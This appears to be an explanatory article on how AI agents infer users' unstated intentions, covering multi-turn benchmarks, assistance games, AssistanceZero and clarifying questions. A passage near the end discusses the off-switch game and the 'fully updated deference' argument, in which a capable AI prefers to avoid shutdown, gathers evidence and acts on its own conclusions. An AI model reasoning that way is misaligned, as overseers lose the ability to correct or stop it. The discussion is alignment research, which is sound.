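# How AI agents work out what users want but have not said

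## What a single prompt leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions for a user, such as running commands, editing files, filling in web forms and buying things. The user usually describes a task in a sentence or two, which rarely covers everything they want. The agent has to work out the rest from the conversation, earlier sessions and what it finds on the machine, or ask. Secretaries and builders face this problem too, but it differs for language models because developers have mostly trained and tested them on single prompts that contain all the information the task needs.

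The request "Free up some space on my laptop" doesn't specify how much space. It also leaves open whether the agent may delete files or should only compress them or move them to another disk, whether it may uninstall programs, and whether it may buy cloud storage. If there are two copies of a folder, the agent can't tell from the request which one the user works from. The user may need 12 gigabytes tonight for a system update, or may just be tired of a warning that pops up every morning. Somebody else may keep files on the same laptop. The agent also has no instructions about when to stop or whether to show the user a list before it changes anything.

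She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, call a request underspecified when its words and the available context together do not settle which actions the user wants. They distinguish this from ambiguity, which is a property of language, as when one word has two meanings. Every word of the laptop request is clear, but the request lacks context. If a window on the screen shows that an update needs 12 gigabytes, and the owner said yesterday that everything in her downloads folder can be deleted, the same request is nearly complete.

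### Instructions, intentions, preferences and interests

An agent that takes on the laptop job could aim at several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

The instruction is what the user literally asked for. An agent that erased the user's photo library would satisfy it. Gabriel's examples are King Midas, who got the golden touch he requested, and a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points and circled forever without finishing the race. The intention is what the user meant to bring about. Here, that is perhaps a working update with nothing of value lost. Gabriel thinks an AI may need a complete model of human language and interaction to grasp the intention, including the culture and institutions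 that let people understand implied meanings.

A preference is a ranking of outcomes or of ways of working, whether or not the user has voiced it. Two people with the same intention can rank the options differently. For example, one would rather lose her old games than pay for storage, while the other would rather pay. An agent can try to infer such rankings from behaviour, but Gabriel points out that many different sets of preferences make the same behaviour optimal, a familiar problem in the theory of reward inference. If nobody has opened a folder for three years, its owner may have forgotten it, or she may keep her wedding photographs there. Behaviour also reveals little about what people prefer in rare situations, such as emergencies.

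A user's interests are what is good for her, whether or not she wants it. If she tells the agent to delete her only backup, her intention is clear, but the deletion is most likely against her interests. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists the ways preferences can mislead. They may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Adaptive preferences form when people learn to want less because they have had little. Gabriel concludes that alignment with intentions is not enough and argues for principles that also account for interests and moral limits. Working out unstated wishes is a narrower problem. The agent has to infer the hidden intent, written θ in formulas, which is the user's intention for the task plus any preferences that bear on it, including the parts she never stated.

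Whether an agent satisfies θ is a separate question from whether it is trying to. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using "alignment" only for what the agent is trying to do. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, he called this property intent alignment, meaning that the AI is trying to do what its user wants. Suppose an agent deletes a folder of exported videos because every sign pointed to junk, but the folder held the only copies. By Christiano's definition, the agent may be aligned but mistaken. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) instead asks for agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, so by its standard the deletion is a failure of alignment. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects how to interpret the experiments on this subject, because nearly all of them measure behavior and reveal little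 about aims.

### Why people leave things out

People leave much unsaid because they take it for granted. Someone who asks a friend to clear a disk wouldn't think to add "but keep my thesis", because the friend would know. People rely on shared background knowledge, but they can't be sure that a machine has it.

Writing a complete prompt also takes effort. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) connects incomplete prompts with the "principle of least effort" that George Zipf described in 1949, and cites an analysis of public chat logs in which minor and severe gaps in instructions were equally common. A full specification of the laptop job would go through the disk folder by folder, and the owner could have cleared the disk herself in the time it took to write.

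A prompt also leaves out cases the user has not thought of. Gabriel borrows the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that intentions are parts of larger plans, which people leave partial and fill in as they go. If the owner has forgotten the 40-gigabyte disk image from an old course, she has no wish about it to put in the prompt. Some users have no view until they see the options, and a separate literature covers that case. The reason a wish is missing matters to an agent, because asking the user will recover a wish she was too busy to type but not one she has not formed.

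### What single-turn training optimises

Developers give chat models much of their helpfulness through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect prompts, have the model write two or more replies to each, and ask people which reply is better. From these comparisons they fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a score r(x, y). The usual assumption links scores to choices like this:

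P(a rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Equal scores mean an even split among raters, and a gap of 1 means that about 73% choose the higher-scoring reply. The developers then adjust the chat model itself, called the policy π, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of π's replies to prompts from the training set. The second is a penalty for drifting away from π₀, the model as it was before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift, and β sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards odd texts that the reward model scores too highly.

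Neither formula contains θ. Each rater judges by her own idea of what the user wanted, and the reward model combines their judgments. Suppose reply A offers to clear temporary files, reply B offers to move old videos to an external drive, and 70 of 100 raters prefer A. The fitted score gap is ln(70/30), about 0.85. If the original model was equally likely to write either reply, the best policy under the objective above has odds of (7/3)^(1/β) in favour of A. Those odds are 7 to 3 when β is 1, and about 4,800 to 1 when β is 0.1. With a weak penalty, almost everyone gets A, including users who would prefer B, as 30 of the raters did.

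A reply that asks the user which she would like does badly here for a different reason. Its benefit comes one turn later, and a rater who compares two finished replies never sees that turn. (Developers can instead reward whole conversations, which is a younger and more expensive line of work.)

### What changes when an agent works over many turns

In single-turn alignment, the prompt contains everything that determines which reply is good, or developers assume it does. An agent can't observe the user's goal directly. Two owners can type the same sentence about their laptops but want different things (different θ), so no rule that chooses an action from the sentence alone will serve both. Formal models called assistance games start from this problem, with a human and an agent who share a goal that only the human knows.

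Evidence about θ then arrives gradually, and some of it overturns earlier conclusions. For example, "Not the Lightroom folder" in the fourth message rules out a plan that seemed sound after the second. The agent's actions also affect what evidence it gets. If it shows the owner her ten largest folders, she notices the forgotten disk image and reacts to it, but if it just clears the temporary files, she writes "thanks" and the disk image never comes up. In the training set-up described above, the developers picked the prompts beforehand, so the agent's reply can't change which prompt comes next.

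A rater can judge a chat reply before anyone relies on it, but an agent's action can also take effect before anyone rates it. A deleted file, for example, is already gone. She et al. describe a user who asks an agent to "handle" a request without saying how. The agent pays overdue tickets, but the user might have wanted it to reject the request or only report it. Paying is one reasonable reading of "handle", and if the agent had only drafted a text, the user could have fixed the mistake with one correction.

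### The same tasks, one piece at a time

None of this would matter much if a model that solves complete tasks also solved them when the information came in instalments. Laban and colleagues tested exactly that. They took about 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks in six areas: Python code, database queries, calls to software tools, school mathematics, table captions and document summaries. They cut each instruction into pieces that together hold the same information. One of the originals runs: Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, how long until he has 60? The five pieces are, in paraphrase:

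1. How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. He is going to fight his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

A model that answers after the fourth piece will get three hours. The fifth piece raises the answer to five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour, leaving a net gain of only twelve.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. It released at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever suited the conversation, so a model that asked a sensible question could get the matching piece in return. Software graded every full answer and counted the best one. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores fell by an average of 39% relative to the same tasks in a single prompt. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on code and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. As a control, the researchers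 put all the pieces into one prompt as a bulleted list, and the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the drop came mainly from spreading the pieces over turns.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times so they could separate ability from luck. They call a model's 90th-percentile score on a task its aptitude, and the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores its unreliability. Aptitude fell by 16% on average. Unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100, so a model that solved a task in one conversation could fail it completely in the next. The transcripts suggest that models did worse because they offered full solutions early, filled the gaps with guesses, and kept building on those solutions after new information contradicted them. Long replies made the problem worse because they introduced more guesses. The two reasoning models in the test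 wrote longer replies than the others and did no better.

Simple remedies helped a little. In the 2026 conference version, Laban and colleagues add that a system prompt warning that the user might reveal things gradually improved performance by one percentage point. Having the user repeat all earlier pieces at every turn raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 with the full prompt.

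The paper won an outstanding-paper award from ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, but it has clear limits. Laban and colleagues describe it as a stress test, not a measurement of natural dialogue. They expect real conversations to go worse, because real users digress and misunderstand things. That is plausible but untested, and real users also complain about wrong answers, which could make their conversations go better than those with the simulated user, who mostly moves on to the next piece of its request. Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a retest by Laban's team in which the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

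Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis. They split the probability of a response R to a conversation C over the possible intents I:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

P(R | I) is the model's skill at a known task, and P(I | C) is its reading of the user. In their account, the model keeps its skill but misreads the user, because it assumes an average user and takes the real user's next fragment as approval of its guess. They consider the early guess rational for a model whose training rewarded helpfulness and punished evasion, and this explanation fits the single-turn objective well. They are much less convincing when they claim that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap, on the grounds that the conversation lacks the necessary information. By the last turn of Laban's conversations,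 all the pieces are present, and the control shows that they suffice. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) also reports that training on multi-turn conversations raised performance on Laban's tasks from 62.6% to 75.1%.

### When the user's intent changes

Laban's simulated user wants the same thing from start to finish. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) lets the intent change. It represents intent as a function (find a restaurant), a set of arguments (New York, vegan) and a record of which arguments the user has disclosed so far. This can change in three ways: the user can reveal an argument, revise one (Brooklyn instead of New York) or switch the function, say from finding a restaurant to booking it, while some arguments carry over.

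The researchers build these conversations backwards from tasks in an existing benchmark, so grading them requires no new answer keys. Each conversation ends with the benchmark task, and the benchmark's own checker grades the last answer. A language model invents the wrong values that the user later corrects and the earlier tasks that lead naturally into the final one. In the main experiment each kind of change happens twice, which makes seven turns. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the nine models, first with the complete task in one prompt and then after the six changes.

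| Model | School maths | Database queries | Search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 66.0 | 49.0 → 34.0 | 72.0 → 0.0 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80.0 → 71.0 | 65.0 → 57.0 | 86.0 → 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75.0 → 72.0 | 51.0 → 40.0 | 86.0 → 84.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76.0 → 53.0 | 36.0 → 15.0 | 76.0 → 76.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 68.0 | 55.0 → 52.0 | 86.0 → 72.0 |
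| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61.0 → 56.0 | 17.0 → 5.0 | 56.0 → 0.0 |

The mathematics column is the most convincing because every model loses between 16 and 23% of its score on 200 problems that these models solve almost without error in one prompt. The coding column is harder to interpret. It covers only 50 tasks, so a single task moves a score by two points, and Tack and colleagues attribute the collapses to agents such as GPT 5.1 using up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through files. DeepSeek V3.2, which lost nothing, had a limit of 200. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two points with the usual limit, so a large drop in coding is not inevitable.

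The three kinds of change reduce performance by very different amounts. GPT 5.5's accuracy on mathematics fell from 99.0 to 96.0 with two reveals, to 97.0 with two revisions, and to 87.5 with two switches of task. Gradual disclosure, the only kind of change in Laban's original test, now seems to do a strong model little harm on easy problems, though the two designs differ too much for a strict comparison. On search, it still lowered GPT 5.5's score from 65.0 to 46.0. That is worse than the 57.0 it scored with all three kinds of change together, although more complicated conversations generally do more damage. With 100 questions, some of this difference may be noise.

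Following Liu's formula, Tack and colleagues also tested separately how well models read the user and how well they execute the task. They asked GPT 5.1 at the end of each turn to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after two reveals, 96% after two revisions and 82% after two switches. So part of the failure comes from misreading the user, mostly when the task changes. They then restated the correct current intent to GPT 5.5 at every turn of the database conversations. Under task switches, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached with a single prompt. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across eight models. Telling the models what the user ultimately wanted helped but did not restore single-turn performance. An agent can be given the right θ and still go wrong, apparently because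 the abandoned versions of the task remain in the conversation and still influence what it does.

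## Assistance games and inferring the user's goal

Tack and colleagues could tell a model the correct intent because they had written it, but an agent on someone's laptop has to infer θ from what the owner says and does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalized that task as what researchers now usually call an assistance game. One player is a human and the other is a robot, which can be any machine that acts, including a language model with access to files.

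The game has these parts:

- a set of states s, such as the files on the disk and what the screen shows
- a set of actions for the human and another for the agent
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible intents θ
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and θ
- a starting distribution P₀ over states and intents, which both players know
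- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

At the start, chance picks a state and an intent from P₀. The human sees both, while the agent sees only the state. At every step the players act, observe each other's actions and receive the same reward. Together they try to maximise

J = E[Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ)]

Unlike the score in single-turn training, this reward depends on θ.

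The game grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from her behaviour by assuming that she acts optimally. That assumption is a problem when the person knows a robot is learning from her, because she may do better by teaching it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

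Suppose θ is 0.52. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who works as if she were alone makes two paperclips. If the robot began with all values of θ equally likely, it concludes that θ is above 0.5 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she had made one of each, the robot would have inferred that she values them about equally and made 50 of each, worth 50. She would give up 0.04 on her own items and gain 3.2 on the robot's. Because the players share the reward, both benefit when she teaches and the robot learns, although neither behavior is written into the rules of the game.

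### From a game to a planning problem

Assistance games are hard to solve because the agent's best action depends on how the human chooses hers. The usual simplification is to fix a user model π_H(a | s, θ), the probability that a user with intent θ says or does a in state s. The agent can then treat the human as part of its environment, which reduces the game to a planning problem with one decision-maker and a hidden θ, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the agent can act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ, so it can discard the rest of the history after updating that belief.

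The agent then needs no separate rules for asking, watching or deferring. The question "Do you still use this folder?" earns no reward and takes the owner a few seconds, so it is worth asking only if her answer depends on θ and could change what the agent does next. The same condition applies to leaving the folder alone for a day to see whether she opens it, or proposing to delete it and waiting for a yes or no. An agent that maximises J does these things when the better decision afterwards is worth the delay. If no answer would change its plan, it doesn't ask, even if the answer would greatly reduce its uncertainty (this reduction is called information gain).

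### Updating the belief

After each thing the user says or does, the agent revises its belief b:

b_new(θ) ∝ b_old(θ) · π_H(a | s, θ)

The agent updates its belief in each intent θ using Bayes' rule. It multiplies its old belief in θ by the user model's probability that a user with that intent would have said or done this. It then divides by the total over all intents so that the probabilities add up to 1.

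Suppose the agent that is freeing up space finds a large folder called "old-projects". It starts with a probability of 0.25 that the owner still needs the folder. Then it sees that she hasn't opened it for a year. Its user model gives this a probability of 0.3 if she needs the folder and 0.9 if she doesn't:

- needed: 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075
- not needed: 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675

The total is 0.75, so the probability that she still needs the folder falls to 0.075 / 0.75 = 0.1.

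Evidence changes the odds only through the ratio of its likelihoods. The year of disuse is three times as likely if the folder is junk, so the odds that she needs it go from 1:3 to 1:9. Her request to free up some space doesn't change the odds, because she would be about as likely to type it whether or not she needed the folder. If she now mentions that she is finishing some old client work, a remark four times as likely from someone who needs the folder, the odds become 4:9 and the probability that she needs it rises to 0.31.

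### When intents are sentences

The agent can list both possibilities for a single folder, but it can't list everything a person might mean by a request. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the assistance game to conversation by writing each intent as a sentence. The state includes all messages so far, and the players' actions include sending messages. The reward is how well the result satisfies θ, minus a penalty for the burden on the user of reading questions, answering them or receiving the wrong action.

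A language model reads the conversation and proposes a small number of intents. For the laptop these might be "She needs 12 gigabytes tonight and doesn't care about her downloads", "She wants the warning to stop and would pay for storage" and "She is clearing the laptop to sell it". The model then scores how consistent each intent is with the conversation, and each score becomes that intent's weight in the belief. When the user writes "Not the Lightroom folder", the intent to sell the laptop should lose weight, since a seller would probably want everything off it. After each message, the model can keep old intents, drop them or propose new ones.

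The strict rule requires the probability that a user with a given intent would type exactly these words. Language models can compute such probabilities, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid them because they often change with typos and text length even when the meaning stays the same. The scores they use instead are therefore a rough substitute for likelihoods. The short list of intents is probably a bigger weakness. If the owner wants to lend the laptop to her son for a week and the model doesn't list that intent, it gets no weight at all. Their system, REVOIR, uses the belief to decide whether a question is worth asking.

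### AssistanceZero

For years researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings, mostly with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human has to build a house by placing and breaking blocks in a simplified version of Minecraft, and only she can see the plan. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 positions and ten block types, counting air. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

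Laidlaw and colleagues began with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns directly from rewards. The PPO assistant contributed nothing to the house, and the best of several improved versions built about 7% of it. They think the reward was too noisy, because it depended partly on the human's moves and because even a sensible guess about the house often lost the assistant a point. Early in training, the assistant mostly learned not to place blocks.

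AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can work out the result of each chess move from the rules, but the assistant isn't told what the human will do next or which blocks are correct, so its network has to predict both. For every position on the grid, the network assigns a probability to each block type. The search uses these predictions to test sequences of actions, and the network learns from the results. With the same simulated human, the new assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's block actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the search was turned off after training.

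The quality of the assistant also depended on the model used to simulate the human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people, and an experienced player helped in half of them. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than these people and predicted their actions badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but completed only about 41% of the house in ten minutes, while real people completed 80%. Models that combined imitation with search completed 75% and produced the best assistants.

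They then compared their assistant with two that learned by imitation. One resembled code autocomplete and acted only when it was confident of the human's next move. The other had additional training to copy the expert helper. The table shows the results with the mixed human model.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Human's block actions | Built by assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 245 | – |
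| Autocomplete | 89.8 | 240 | 2.3 |
| Copy of expert helper | 90.4 | 241 | 2.9 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6 | 179 | 26.0 |

A test with real players produced the same ranking. Each player built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four, in random order, were alone, with the expert-imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. Players rated the human expert's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the imitating assistant's at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

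This is good evidence that an agent can act on uncertain goals in a large space, but weaker evidence that assistance games beat current methods for training language models. The imitator had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, and the researchers didn't compare their method with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to single block moves. Mistakes in Minecraft are also easy to fix, because a player can break a wrong block in one action. In addition, a program can score every block exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to extend the method to chat, with messages as actions, one language model as the user and another as the judge, but they didn't test this.

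### Hidden goals and mistaken users

An ordinary language model has no explicit belief over goals unless a developer builds one around it. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether such models can infer hidden goals anyway. In their example, a bank customer asks a chatbot to pay her rent. She expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month, but it pays at once from her current account and triggers overdraft fees. Her request leaves out a goal because she is wrong about how the chatbot will carry it out.

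The experiment used 500 planning problems from five standard domains, including stacking blocks and operating planetary rovers. Each human had two to six goals, and the researchers withheld some of them from the robot. They also gave the human false beliefs about the starting situation, so her plan would work only if those beliefs were true. The language model received the robot's incomplete list of goals, the actual starting situation, the human's beliefs about it and her plan, and had to name all her goals. Under the update rule, her plan is evidence about her goals because people are more likely to include an action if one of their goals requires it.

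Qwen3.5-27B got the best result, on the rover problems. It found 75% of the individual hidden goals but got the complete hidden set right in only 56% of problems. It got the full set of goals, including those the robot already had, right in 52% of the rover problems and 12% of the satellite problems. No model asked a question unprompted, but this is weak evidence about whether models ask when they should, because the prompts told them to name the goals.

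Sikes and Sreedharan then told the models to ask questions, which were answered by another language model that had been given the true goals. With one version of the prompt, Gemma-4-26B got 47% of the block-stacking problems right, up from 11%. With the other version, Qwen fell from 52% to 37% on the rover problems. The answers to the questions were often unhelpful in ways a person's might not be. Some listed the goals, which made inference unnecessary, and others contained false statements. After asking questions, Qwen included goals the human didn't have in 36% of its own answers, up from 11%. The tested models were all open and had at most 70 billion parameters, so the scores don't measure what the strongest systems of 2026 can do.

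### When the user model is wrong

The update rule gives reliable results only if its likelihoods are accurate. Suppose the laptop's owner keeps archives and would leave a needed folder unopened for a year with probability 0.8, but the agent assumed 0.3. The correct posterior is then 0.2 / 0.875, or about 0.23, more than twice the agent's 0.1. Suppose also that deleting an unneeded folder gains 10 points and deleting a needed one loses 50. At 0.1, deletion has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it looks better than doing nothing. At 0.23, the expected value is about −3.7. The agent's arithmetic is correct, but more evidence of the same kind would only make it more confident in the wrong answer.

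Many user models assume that people choose nearly optimally, with some random error. This assumption fails for people who are still finding out what they like, because an early choice may be an experiment. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies such users in a game of repeated choices between options of unknown value, and proves a lower bound on the loss that assuming near-optimal choices can cause.

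Developers can reduce the problem by fitting the user model to real behaviour, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with their recordings. Developers can also give the agent several user models and let it infer which one fits, for example by using the owner's other folders to judge whether she is an archivist. This helps only if one of the models is roughly right. Stored history from earlier sessions gives the agent more data to fit, though it may be out of date.

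### When the agent is sure

Even an agent that infers well faces a different objection, which is that in an assistance game it defers because it is uncertain, so learning more about the user takes away its reason to defer. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, who knows this value, but the robot doesn't. Switching off is worth zero.

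A human who always chooses correctly allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting is then never worse than acting, because she blocks only the actions that would have hurt her. The gain from waiting over the robot's next best option is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

With the payoffs above and a probability of 0.1 that the owner needs the folder, deleting at once is worth 4 and waiting for her decision is worth 9, so Δ is 5. If the probability falls to 0.01, deleting is worth 9.4 and waiting 9.9, so Δ is 0.5, and if the probability is zero, Δ is also zero.

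Real people also make mistakes. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whichever answer is right. The agent still does better to wait when the probability is 0.1, but below about 0.02 it does better to delete without waiting for her answer. Sometimes we want a machine not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car with a toddler as its only passenger shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result when the human communicates her preferences first. If she is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

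Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on an AI alignment website, takes the objection further. A capable AI can foresee that it will learn more about what humans want, so it may prefer to avoid being switched off now, gather all the evidence it can, and act on its conclusions. Making some of the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help. If the AI can't learn which goal is right from anything humans do, it can't learn it from their decision to switch it off either, so it acts on the average of the remaining possibilities.

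Arbital concedes that an AI whose updates reliably led to what people really value would be safe without deference. The danger is an AI that becomes certain of something false because its starting assumptions left out the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the dispute, gives the example of an AI that sincerely tries to satisfy human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips, and is unsure only about which colour humans like best. So the deference objection depends heavily on the user-model objection, but it is still serious because nobody can check that an agent's list of possible intents includes the right one. In the laptop example, requiring the owner's approval before any permanent deletion works whatever the agent believes, but the developer has to impose that rule from outside the assistance game.

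Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, offer a partial answer from within it. (A corrigible agent is one that people can correct.) A human and a robot are building one of two shapes, and each has one block left. Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human wants A and puts her block at the side. A robot that reads her move literally, as a step in the task, assumes that someone who wants A always does this and someone who wants B does it half the time. If it gave A a probability of 0.2 before her move, it now gives A a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, so it puts its block on top and completes B. It would also have built B if she had started on top. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, she has no move that gets her A.

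A robot that reads her move as a signal does better. When she puts her block at the side, it infers that she wants A, because a person who wanted B would have put the block on top to avoid confusion. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal strategy, and the human can correct the robot whatever its prior beliefs. They tested the method in simulation, with no human participants.

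The method depends on users who signal. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with a shared payoff, a literal robot with a human who teaches does better than a robot that expects teaching with a human who doesn't. In the block example, if 80% of users want B, the literal robot builds the right shape for 80% of users, whether or not they signal. The signal-reading robot is right every time with users who signal, but only 60% of the time with users who don't, because half of those who want B start at the side, which the robot reads as a request for A. Still, people who want A can never get it from the literal robot, while people who want B can learn to put their block on top so that the signal-reading robot builds it.

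## Asking questions to find out what a user wants

The robot in the block game had to infer a shape from a single move, but an agent that can send messages can also ask questions. Unlike a longer prompt, questions can raise cases the user hasn't thought of, such as the forgotten disk image on the laptop, and can build on earlier answers. If the owner says that everything from her old job can be deleted, the agent doesn't have to ask about each folder from that job.

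People also overestimate how much their prompts cover. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) asked participants to describe in writing which online articles they like, and to rate from 1 to 7 how well the description covered their preferences. The average rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9 after they saw a set of test articles. In another task, a participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

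### Kinds of question

An open question, such as "Which files matter most to you?", lets the files' owner bring up things the agent never considered, but she has to think and type, and the agent has to interpret her reply. A yes/no question, such as "Do you still need old-projects?", takes her a second to answer but covers only what the agent already had in mind. It can still be broad, since a yes to "May I delete any video that you also have on the external drive?" could cover hundreds of files.

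An agent can also show her an example, such as one video, and ask whether to delete it. She can answer easily because she doesn't have to come up with a rule, but her answer doesn't reveal her reason. She might keep the video because it shows her wedding or because it is the only copy. Asking her to choose between two options, such as losing her old games or paying for storage, shows how she weighs one against the other. Separate questions wouldn't show this, because she would say that she wants to keep the games and that she doesn't want to pay.

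### The GATE experiment

Li and colleagues compared several of these formats under the name generative active task elicitation (GATE). In GATE, a language model writes questions one at a time, taking the earlier answers into account, and a model then uses the transcript to predict the user's decisions. The aim is to predict those decisions accurately while taking little of the user's time and effort. The experiment fixed the time at five minutes and compared the accuracy of the predictions.

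Each of the 388 participants did one of three tasks: deciding which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text are acceptable email addresses. GPT-4 asked some of them open questions, asked others yes/no questions, and invented examples for a third group to judge. A fourth group wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. In the article task, two more groups labelled real articles, chosen at random for one group and from across 15 clusters of similar articles for the other.

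Participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had written. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers measured how far this score had risen above its starting level after each minute, then calculated the area under the curve of these gains over time. This measure gives higher scores to methods that get useful information early.

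Yes/no questions beat written prompts in all three tasks, although the bread task had too few participants to show a significant difference. GATE methods beat written prompts in 7 of 10 comparisons by this measure, and in 6 of 10 when speed didn't count. For articles, they also did significantly better than both kinds of labelling, and open questions did best. For email addresses, written prompts gave slightly worse predictions than no information, which may be noise. Participants generally found answering yes/no questions or judging examples less demanding than writing a prompt.

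This was early evidence that a language model could interview people usefully without special training, while later work such as STaR-GATE trains models to ask questions. But the gains were uneven, and each group had only 19 to 31 people, all from the United States. GPT-4 also made all the predictions, so a method could score well partly because its transcripts were easy for GPT-4 to use.

### Entropy and information gain

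The GATE prompts told GPT-4 to write the most informative question it could, but didn't define "informative". Information theory has a definition, which starts from the entropy of the agent's belief b:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ)

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the agent is certain, 1 when two intents are equally likely, and 2 when four are. The information gain of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer y:

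IG(q) = H(b) − Σ P(y | q) · H(b after y)

To calculate the expected entropy after asking a question, the agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule for each possible answer, then averages the resulting entropies, weighting each by how likely that answer is.

In the laptop example, the agent gives a probability of 0.1 that the owner still needs old-projects. The entropy of that belief is

0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits

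If she always answers correctly, either answer brings the entropy to zero, so the agent gains 0.47 bits by asking "Do you still need old-projects?" Now suppose the agent will also write her a report on what it removed, and thinks she is equally likely to want a list or a table. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, so the agent gains 1 bit by asking "Would you like the report as a list or a table?" If she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the gains fall to 0.21 and 0.53 bits. These figures don't include how bad a wrong guess would be for her.

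An agent can't list every possible intent behind an open-ended request, so it can't sum over them. *CLAIM* (2026) measures the entropy of answers instead. Several language models answer the user's request, and the system groups their answers by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. It then simulates the user's reply to each candidate question, has the models answer again, and selects the question that reduces the entropy most. One weakness is that the answers can also differ because the models lack facts that the user may not be able to supply.

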